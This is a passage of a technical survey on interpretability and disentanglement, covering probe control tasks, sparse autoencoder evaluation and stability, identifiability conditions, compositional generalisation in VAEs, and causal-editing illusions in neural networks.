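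### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as "plural noun" and "past-tense verb". For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, in about the same proportions as the real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. They made up these tags after ELMo was trained, so ELMo can't have learned them. A probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

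| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The two probes of the first layer are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer can learn nearly any tagging it is given, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. It could have memorised the real tags, though this doesn't show that it did. Ranking the two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reverses their order. Probes of the first layer may be slightly more accurate because that layer makes each word's identity easier to read, and most words have a usual part of speech.

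The last row of the table randomises the network instead of the labels. A probe reaches 96.3 per cent accuracy on a recurrent layer with random weights placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. Training the layer raises the accuracy to 97.2 per cent, so most of that accuracy comes from the word vectors and the probe. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) also found that probes did strikingly well on untrained recurrent networks, but only when the probes had plenty of labelled examples. A similar comparison for the knee X-rays would show how much of the probe's 0.72 correlation with the concepts depended on what the network had learned.

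### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, which need a list of factors, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find the factors in a language model's activations without one. They rest on the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that it represents more concepts than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This works if only a few concepts are active at once.

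An SAE approximates each activation vector x as a sum of directions d_j from a large dictionary:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_{j=1}^{m}z_j\,d_j,$$

where b is a constant vector and most of the coefficients z_j are zero. (In this literature z stands for the code, not for generative factors.) An encoder computes the coefficients from x, and a decoder holds the directions. In the basic version, training minimises

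$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\textstyle\sum_j |z_j|\big],$$

so that each active coefficient has to justify its cost. Newer versions control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for every input, BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU discards coefficients below a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs train a series of nested dictionaries. Afterwards a person or another language model names each direction by examining the texts that activate it most.

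The language model's training objective is to predict text, not to produce sparse sums. The analyst imposes the sparse form, the dictionary size and the number of active directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) will return a dictionary whether or not the model uses anything like one, so its output needs a null baseline as much as a probe's does.

### Planting features and looking for them

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used artificial activations made from chosen features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each sample by adding about 20 of them with random positive weights. In one data set, all the features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000, to imitate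 the long tail of rare features in real models. The researchers set each SAE's dictionary size and average number of active features to the correct values.

Reconstruction was measured by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Recovery was measured by the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the nearest learned direction. When the planted features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. In the long-tailed data, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent.

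A rough calculation shows why reconstruction is a weak test here. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the part along that direction removes about 12 per cent of the vector's squared length. If each later step removes the same share of what remains, about 8 per cent of the original squared length (0.88²⁰) is left after 20 steps. A dictionary unrelated to the planted features could therefore explain around 90 per cent of the variance, given a careful enough search for the coefficients. The SAEs do worse because their encoders compute all the coefficients in one pass.

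TopK's near-perfect result with equal frequencies shows that those data contain enough information to identify the features, so the other architectures' failures came from the architectures themselves. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

The recovery percentages for the long-tailed data are higher if one counts occurrences instead of features, because recovery was concentrated among the most common features. If an SAE recovered exactly the most common 8 per cent of features, these would account for about 55 per cent of all the times a feature was active. The most common 43 per cent, the share TopK recovered, would account for nearly 99 per cent. That may be enough to summarise typical activations, but not to find a rare and dangerous behaviour.

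Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because their planted features are independent and real ones are correlated. But their test is probably harder than the real problem in one respect, because its features overlap more and are therefore more difficult to tell apart. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with planted features, measures this overlap by the average cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbour, ignoring sign. The average is about 0.37 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. It would be only about 0.09 for 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model, even though the ratio of directions to dimensions is the same.

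The same four architectures ranked similarly on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. When 100 active directions were allowed, the average cosine between true and learned features was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the others, although all four explained at least 84 per cent of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore did not guarantee good recovery of the true features on more than one artificial data set.

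### Freezing part of the dictionary at random

On real activations, researchers usually judge an SAE by proxy scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE would score if it could not learn part of its decomposition. They trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Alongside the ordinary SAEs they trained three baselines:

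- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so the contexts that activate each direction are largely fixed in advance. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

The comparison used four measures: reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. To measure interpretability, a language model describes a direction from texts that activate it, and a second copy uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Sparse probing picks the single best direction for a known concept, such as positive sentiment, and tests how accurately it classifies texts. Causal editing transfers some coefficients from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo"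 to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French. The editing score averages the success rates for changing the target and leaving everything else unchanged.

In the headline comparison, the best baseline for each measure scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE; 0.69 for sparse probing, against 0.72; and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72. In the fuller results for BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds, no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure.

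| Score | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, best direction | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, best five | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The baselines came close to the trained SAEs but did not equal them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Meta's Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing with one direction, and 20 of 30 for editing. But the lead is small for a method meant to learn the directions, and guessing would score 0.5 on sparse probing.

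Outside that one layer of Gemma, the editing test barely worked for any of the dictionaries, so its results are little evidence either way. An edit that changes nothing gets no credit for the target and full credit for leaving everything else alone, so it scores about 0.5. In Gemma's later layer and in Llama, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. One frozen-decoder baseline in Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and classified concepts at chance.

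### What parity with a baseline implies

The baselines are only partly random, so they don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing real. They all train on the same activations, and even the one with a frozen encoder learns which direction to add when one of its random patterns appears. The language model is also fully trained, and freezing half of an SAE doesn't change that. If the model's activations separate positive from negative reviews, then some of 73,728 random readouts will tend to separate them too, and sparse probing picks the best one.

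The soft-frozen decoder is further from random than its name suggests. Take a starting direction d₀ and any feature f perpendicular to it. The direction

$$d=0.8\,d_0+0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any direction getting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out close alignment. It leaves plenty of room for a partial one. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with the feature, and editing then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The frozen decoder, whose directions cannot move at all, is the cleaner test of whether learned directions matter, and for editing they evidently did.

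The baselines undermine the use of these scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's own features. If an SAE with mostly random directions gets 0.87 for interpretability, then a score of 0.90 is nearly as likely whether or not the trained directions match those features. The similar scores are much weaker evidence that the trained features are false, because a dictionary with many true features could also get 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs.

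TopK recovered planted features far better than the alternatives, but on real activations its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the artificial data. By their own argument, the scores used in the real-data comparison do not distinguish recovery from failure, so they cannot show whether TopK recovers features in a real model.

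Another baseline uses a language model with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found seemingly interpretable directions in models that had never been trained. Many of these directions probably reflect the input, since even a random network responds similarly to repeated uses of a word, so an interpretable direction may not be something the model has learned.

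### The number of active directions

SAEs also depend on the average number of directions active at once, a setting that analysts often treat as a matter of taste. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026; first posted in 2025) shows that a wrong value produces wrong features.

Suppose that feature A is always present and feature B accompanies it half the time. The two features are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the SAE may use only one direction per input. If it uses A, it reconstructs A perfectly but misses B whenever B appears, for an average squared error of 0.5. If it uses a direction that leans 32 degrees from A towards B, it makes a small error on both kinds of input, and the average falls to 0.19. Training on reconstruction therefore pushes the SAE towards the mixture rather than the true feature.

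Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted five perpendicular features, of which two were active on average. An SAE allowed two active directions found all five. They started another SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active directions, and training moved it away from that solution. When one feature tended to occur with each of the other four, the SAE mixed some of it into the directions for those four. When that feature tended to be absent in the presence of the others, the SAE mixed in a negative amount. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active directions had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct one.

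Allowing too many active directions also mixed features, but many directions remained correct. To find the right number without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the value at which the learned directions overlap least, because mixtures that share a component point in similar directions. The true features in their tests were perpendicular, so low overlap was bound to be a good sign. In Gemma-2-2B, the method's choice coincided with the best sparse probing performance. This is some independent support, but sparse probing scores only weakly separate trained dictionaries from partly random ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active directions.

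This can't explain the failures that Korznikov and colleagues found with planted features, because they had set the number correctly. But the two studies differ greatly in how crowded the features were. In the other study, fifty perpendicular features fit easily into 100 dimensions, and BatchTopK recovered them exactly when given the right setting. Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, and BatchTopK recovered almost none.

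### Training again with another seed or less data

If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, retraining it should give much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Their SAEs, with about 131,000 directions and trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features between runs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than those trained with the basic penalty, even at equal sparsity. TopK also did best with planted features, so its success there doesn't carry over to stability in real models.

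The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. This fits the planted-feature results, in which SAEs mostly found the common features.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations with one trained on 500 million. They paired each direction in one dictionary with a single direction in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a pair as strictly matched if it appeared in both pairings and both cosines exceeded 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

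| Training tokens | BatchTopK, pairings agree | BatchTopK, strictly matched | Basic SAE, pairings agree | Basic SAE, strictly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

SAEs trained on far less data reconstructed almost as well as the large run, and several other scores didn't improve steadily with more data. Two SAEs can therefore do equally well on the usual tests with largely different dictionaries. A pairing of directions can also be nearly meaningless. In one poorly aligned pair, one direction responded to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting.

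Even the stricter figures may overstate the method's success. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish, the matched directions have the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of directions, this would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement comes from those weights and not from the activations. Comparing each dictionary with its own starting weights, or repeating the large run with a new seed, would show how much.

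Runs with different results may still have found something. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that unstable features cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. The runs may recover the same plane but different axes within it, like the rotated codes for size and hue. In that case, the plane is better supported as a property of the model's activations than any single named direction.

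### Conditions for recovery

Some researchers have looked for assumptions under which an SAE must find the right features. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that the activations form a matrix

$$X=HV,$$

with one row of X per token. The rows of V are the true features, and each row of H holds a small number of non-negative weights. Their algorithm adjusts the bias of each unit so that it is active about as often as intended, neither too frequently nor never. They prove that a simplified version recovers every feature if the data come from this model and meet further conditions. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a more practical version gave more consistent features across runs than the methods they compared it with.

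The proof needs the true weights to be non-negative. Chen, Sheen and colleagues defend this by arguing that the opposite of a feature would usually be a different concept. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allow negative weights, citing evidence that ordinary SAEs often learn pairs of opposite directions, which waste space and make the code harder to identify. Both choices are plausible, but an SAE's reconstruction error alone wouldn't show which one describes the language model.

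Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello ask only for agreement between runs, a weaker goal than matching the true features. They prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not be enough, because the same activation can have several sparse codes. For example, take three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The point (2, 1) can be written as twice the first direction plus the second, or as the first plus √2 times the third. Both codes are exact and use two directions, but they correspond to different sets of concepts.

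A condition called restricted isometry rules this out. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for a small δ and every sufficiently sparse code z, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. In other words, adding up a few directions must roughly preserve the length of the code. The three directions above fail, because the code (1, 1, −√2) has a squared length of 4 and adds up to zero. Checking every combination in a large dictionary is impossible, so Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello check only combinations that arise from pairs of codes observed in the data. If this weaker condition holds, reconstruction is good, the data are dense enough and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then separate runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes. They report better stability and lower reconstruction error than standard TopK.

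These conditions are useful partly because one can measure some of them in a trained SAE, but they don't show that the language model computes with the recovered directions.

### Changing the model to fit the dictionary

Researchers can train a language model to meet such conditions. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, insert a trained SAE into the model, so that later layers receive its reconstruction in place of the original activations. This normally makes the model worse at predicting text. They then freeze the SAE and train small additions to the model's weights to bring its predictions with the SAE as close as possible to the original model's.

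Adapting only the layers after the SAE, with 15 million tokens of training, closed between 30 and 55 per cent of the gap in prediction loss for SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. The activations entering the SAE were unchanged, so it represented them no better than before, but the later layers became better at working with the reconstruction. For TopK SAEs, the training also adapted earlier layers, which can move the activations themselves towards sums that the dictionary can represent well.

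*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) also shapes the dictionary. The researchers trained an SAE with a penalty on overlap between its directions, then fixed those directions and inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B so that no information could bypass it. They fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems with only 20 directions active at a time. Barez and colleagues describe this as a possible way around the identifiability problem, because directions that barely overlap give each activation a unique code, which lets a method recover the features reliably.

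That reliability is a property of the adapted model. The researchers chose the form of the dictionary, fixed its directions, and trained the model to express its activations in them, so finding those directions afterwards recovers what they imposed. Using this as evidence that the original Gemma had the same features would be circular. The circularity matters much less to someone who plans to deploy the adapted model, because the dictionary is now part of how that model works, like the named units in a concept bottleneck. The codes can still have leakage, and the directions can be misnamed.

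If a model needs only a small change to work through a dictionary, its activations may already have been close to the required form, or the network may be flexible enough to adapt just as easily to many dictionaries, including arbitrary ones. One could test this by fine-tuning the same model around an SAE with a frozen random decoder, using the same sparsity and the same amount of training. If the model needed much less adaptation to reach the same loss with the learned dictionary than with the random one, that would be evidence that its original activations were already close to the form the learned dictionary requires.

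## Tests whose outcome the imposed factors do not fix

Comparing how much a model must adapt to a learned dictionary with how much it must adapt to a random one is informative because the result could go either way, no matter how easy the learned directions are to find afterwards. Likewise, any test of what a model does on its own must be one the model could fail even after recovering every imposed factor perfectly.

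A model that recovers the labelled factors perfectly will pass any further test scored against the same labels, so passing cannot support another claim, such as that later layers use the size dimension. Researchers can learn more by testing the model on combinations of factors that were missing from training, using its latent code for a different task, or changing part of the code and observing the output.

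### Combinations missing from training

Suppose a model is trained on images in which squares appear only on the left, but ellipses and hearts appear everywhere. If it represents shape and position separately, it should be able to reconstruct a square on the right. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, using VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs trained to reconstruct images from dSprites and Shapes3D.

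Their easiest test removed one combination of all the factors. On dSprites, they divided each of the five factors into three bins, so this was one of 243 combinations. A harder test removed every image with a particular pairing of factor values, such as squares on the right, which make up a sixth of dSprites. The hardest removed a range of values altogether, for example every shape on the right.

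All the models passed the easiest test and failed the other two, regardless of their disentanglement score, but they failed in different ways. When the correct output was a square on the right, the more entangled models tended to produce a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones produced the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder without an encoder, giving it the true factor values as its code. Such a code is perfectly disentangled by any metric, but the decoder still failed to draw the missing pairings. Perfect recovery of the factors was therefore not enough for this kind of generalisation.

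Reconstruction might give a decoder little reason to learn how factors combine, so the model was tested on a task that required it. The model received two images and an instruction naming a factor, and had to redraw the first image with that factor taken from the second. The table gives the results, with error measured as negative log-likelihood.

| Left out of training | DCI disentanglement | Error, training images | Error, test images |
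|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all factors | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| All images with one pairing | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| A range of values | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The model with the middle result is also the least disentangled, so this table alone can't separate the effect of the code from the difficulty of the test. The decoder that received the true factors provides clearer evidence.

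How much passing a test shows depends on which factor combinations training left out. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes this with an index c, the minimum number of listed factors that each test image shares with its closest training image. With three factors and c = 2, a model that mixes shape with size can still succeed if training included the right pairing of shape and size. At c = 1, some test images contain no familiar pairing, and the mixed code does not help. By the same reasoning, the easiest test of Montero and colleagues could hardly expose entanglement, because training had included every combination of four factor values.

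Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 supervised image models on six data sets, varying c while keeping the number of training images and combinations constant. Accuracy mostly rose with c. No model performed well on values it had never seen (c = 0), and almost every model was perfect when the test combinations were familiar. They also designed networks to favour processing each attribute separately, which improved accuracy by 23 per cent over the baselines. This is evidence that building in the separation helps, but not that ordinary networks learn it without such a design.

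### Why separate factors fail to combine

*Lost in Latent Space*, a follow-up by Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), examined whether the decoder alone was responsible for the failure to draw a right-hand square. It studied the codes of models whose latent dimensions matched the factors with scores above 0.95. The encoders also misplaced the new combinations, often moving them towards combinations from training. Networks trained simply to output the true factor values made the same kind of error. A high disentanglement score thus describes a code on the images used to measure it, and the separation between factors may not hold for new combinations.

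When Montero and colleagues left out certain combinations of floor colour and wall colour in Shapes3D, the models encoded and drew them correctly. Floor and wall occupy different pixels, so a model can learn each colour from its own region. The models failed with combinations of shape and position, which jointly determine the same pixels. Success with floor and wall colours is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how factors combine.

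In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison of 17 approaches, using more than 2,000 models. For the disentanglement methods, they froze the encoder and trained a readout to predict the factors. All the approaches did worse on unfamiliar factor values or combinations than on a random split of the data, and the drop was largest on photographs of a robot arm. Networks trained directly on factor labels generally outperformed the disentanglement methods.

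Among the disentanglement methods, the DCI score had a correlation of 0.63 with accuracy on the test images. The two measures are not fully independent, because Schott and colleagues calculated DCI on the codes of both the training and test images, so a code that stays aligned with the factors on the test images will tend to do well on both. They also gave the readout an artificial code that was correct for every test image, apart from the order and signs of the factors, and the readout predicted the factors almost perfectly. This result was nearly guaranteed, since the readout only had to undo those differences, but it does show that the problem lies in the encoders.

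When a single factor took an unfamiliar value, the models usually estimated it as closer to the training average than it was, but still predicted the other factors well. Even networks with no disentanglement objective could get one factor wrong and still predict the rest well.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, traced what happens inside a decoder that starts with separate factors. Their networks received a horizontal and a vertical coordinate and had to draw a blurred spot there. Training covered every value of each coordinate, but no spots in a central square of the image. Asked for one of those, the networks drew several spots, some sharing the requested horizontal coordinate and others the vertical one. Liang and colleagues compare this with a rule for similarity between two positions,

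$$K=\kappa_x+\kappa_y-\kappa_x\kappa_y,$$

where κ_x is 1 if the horizontal coordinates match and 0 otherwise, and κ_y does the same for the vertical ones. K is 1 if either coordinate matches, so the network superimposes remembered images that are each half right. Measurements layer by layer showed the two coordinates becoming mixed on the way to the output.

Adding training images of plain vertical and horizontal stripes, one for each coordinate value, largely solved the problem. The number of training images needed then grew in proportion to the image's width instead of the cube of the width. The stripes also showed the network which two factors to combine, so adding them is itself a way of imposing those factors. Liang and colleagues stress that they studied a toy task and that large models may behave differently.

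Some evidence from larger models favours disentanglement. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study of CLIP, a family of networks that match images with captions, in which the models with more disentangled codes were better at recognising unfamiliar pairings of attribute and object. The models may have differed in other ways that explain both the disentanglement and the better recognition. The citing paper itself argues that perfect performance on new combinations requires a code that adds up a separate component for each concept. Such a code could be necessary without being sufficient, so this argument is compatible with the failures above. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation unclear and treats interacting factors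 as the hard case.

### Usefulness for another task

If separate factors are a good way to organise information, another model should need fewer examples when it starts from them. Locatello and colleagues looked for this effect in their study of more than 14,000 models but could not confirm it. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, however, van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues (2019) trained 3,600 reasoning models on codes from 360 models trained without labels, and found that disentangled codes led to faster learning from fewer examples.

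Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the generative factors from the code. Van Steenkiste and colleagues used puzzles like Raven's matrices, in which a solver works out the rule behind a grid of images and picks the missing image. For example, size might stay constant along each row.

Suppose a row has three squares with sizes 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and hues 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. In a code that stores size and hue separately, the first coordinate is constant, and a solver can find the rule from that coordinate alone. In the mixed code with a = (size + hue)/√2 and b = (size − hue)/√2, both coordinates change from square to square and only their sum is constant, so the solver has to find that sum first. Predicting size from the mixed code is much easier, because a linear model needs just two weights and the labels provide the target. Mixing can therefore make the rule slower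 to find while barely affecting size prediction.

Predicting the factors is also a poor independent test. DCI already relies on the same kind of prediction, so validating DCI this way largely repeats the measurement. If each dimension equals a factor, the classifier only has to select the right dimension. The task should therefore favour disentangled codes, which makes the negative result of Locatello and colleagues more striking. One plausible reason for that result is that a strong penalty can discard information while it separates factors, and no readout can recover that information from the code.

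Recent results on the same kind of task are also mixed. In the few-label comparison in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, EncDiff has higher DCI disentanglement than DyGA on both Shapes3D and a set of computer-drawn robot scenes. But with 100 labels instead of 10,000, EncDiff keeps only 77 per cent of its accuracy on Shapes3D, against 86 per cent for DyGA, and 70 per cent on the robot scenes, against 76. The paper's own method scores highest on everything, but on the robot scenes its lead over DyGA in this test is only 0.2 percentage points, well within the reported variation.

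The puzzles are a better test than factor prediction, but they aren't wholly independent of the listed factors, because their rules refer to them. If someone wrote puzzles in which *a* stayed constant along each row, the mixed code would have the advantage. A stronger test would use a task that people chose for reasons unrelated to the list, as with the gene-disruption classifiers described earlier. Even then, success would show that the code suits a new learner, but not that the original model uses the factor or that the code handles new combinations better. Montero and colleagues reviewed the earlier work and concluded that the benefit was mainly in learning from fewer examples.

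### Changing part of the code

Researchers can test whether a model uses a factor by changing the corresponding part of its latent code and leaving the rest alone. If a dimension represents colour, changing it should change the colour in the output and nothing else. Edits to concept layers work the same way.

Reddy, Godfrey and Balasubramanian (2022), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, proposed two scores that separate the assignment of dimensions from their effects. They begin by assigning to each factor i a set of latent dimensions Z_i. Their unconfoundedness score (UC) checks whether different factors have different dimensions:

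$$\mathrm{UC}=1-\operatorname*{average}_{i<j}\frac{|Z_i\cap Z_j|}{|Z_i\cup Z_j|}.$$

It is 1 if no two factors share a dimension and 0 if all of them have the same set.

Their counterfactual generativeness score (CG) measures how changing the dimensions affects decoded images. For an image of a square, they change the dimensions assigned to shape, decode the result, and record how much a separately trained classifier's probability for "square" changes. They then repeat this, changing all the other dimensions instead. Ideally the two effects are 1 and 0. To compute CG, they average the signed difference between the two effects over images, take the absolute value, and average that over factors. The table gives their results for dSprites with one dimension per factor.

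| Model | DCI disentanglement | UC | CG |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| FactorVAE | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The five factors of dSprites form ten pairs, so a UC of 0.90 means that only one pair shares a dimension. DIP-VAE reaches this score even though it shows almost no disentanglement by DCI. Giving a factor its own dimension evidently did little to make its effect on the output distinct. Training with labels for a tenth of the images did not raise any model's CG above 0.18.

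A low CG does not always mean that the factors are entangled. Reddy and colleagues also built CANDLE, a set of 12,546 rendered images of objects in realistic scenes, where some factors have common causes. For example, large objects don't appear indoors. Their models reproduced the backgrounds but often left out the object, and a decoder that doesn't draw the object cannot show a change in its shape. Conversely, because the CG formula takes an absolute value, a model would also get a perfect score if the dimensions assigned to shape did nothing and all the others controlled it.

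*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* describes a more visual test. An encoder turns an image into 20 vectors, and a second network generates an image from them. The researchers encode a source image and a target image, replace one of the source's vectors with the target's, and generate an image from the edited set. In the published examples, the new image has the target's wall colour or object shape but otherwise matches the source.

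Nobody labelled the vectors, so a swap could have changed several attributes at once. The examples are therefore evidence that the vectors control attributes separately. The design does guarantee that the generator depends on the vectors in some way, because they are its only information about the source image. The main weakness is that the paper shows selected examples and doesn't report how often swaps succeed. Swapping every vector in thousands of image pairs and recording what changed with independent classifiers would show how typical the examples are. Shapes3D also contains every combination of its factors, so a swap there can succeed without producing a new combination.

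### Edits that work for the wrong reason

In a network without labelled dimensions, researchers first have to find the part to change, often by searching for a direction in the activations where copying the value from one input to another changes the answer as expected. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can change the answer through a pathway that the network does not normally use for the factor.

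A small invented network shows how. It has three activations and answers "red" if h₃ + 3h₂ is positive, and "blue" otherwise. Red images give (1, 0, 1) and blue images give (−1, 0, −1). The network therefore reads colour from h₃. The value of h₁ also follows colour, but nothing reads it, and h₂ is always 0. Now copy the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a blue image into a red one:

$$h'=h_{\text{red}}+\big((h_{\text{blue}}-h_{\text{red}})\cdot v\big)\,v=(0,-1,1).$$

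The output becomes 1 − 3 = −2, so the answer changes to "blue". The edit appears to succeed without changing h₃. The difference in h₁ pushed h₂ to a value that never occurs in normal operation. Copying h₁ alone or h₂ alone would have changed nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. A search that rewards any change in the answer does not exclude them. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the diagnosis in a published reply, arguing that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the edits. Despite this dispute, it is still useful to check whether the edited activations resemble ones that the network produces by itself. In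 the example above, an h₂ of −1 would fail this check.

Causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm instead of one factor. Researchers propose an algorithm with named variables and look for a map between those variables and the network's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether both give the same answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

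The reason is easiest to see with a short list of inputs. If every input produces a different activation vector, a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. It assigns each vector whatever values the algorithm needs, and when those values are changed, it selects a vector from which the network gives the required answer. The match then comes from the map, although the researcher credits it to the network. Sutter and colleagues achieved a perfect match on the sentence-completion task using language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

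Restricting the map to linear functions makes a match harder to obtain, but it assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers can at least fit the same kind of map to an untrained network as a null baseline. This baseline matters because partly random sparse autoencoders rivalled trained ones at causal editing.

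### The same image from different internals

Edits and activations matter because a network's output alone reveals little about how the network is organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each generate a single image by computing a colour for every pixel position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others by ordinary gradient descent to produce the same images.

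The evolved and trained networks produced practically identical outputs but differed internally. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth and changing another could make an eye wink. Comparable changes in the trained network distorted the picture without isolating any meaningful part. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled.

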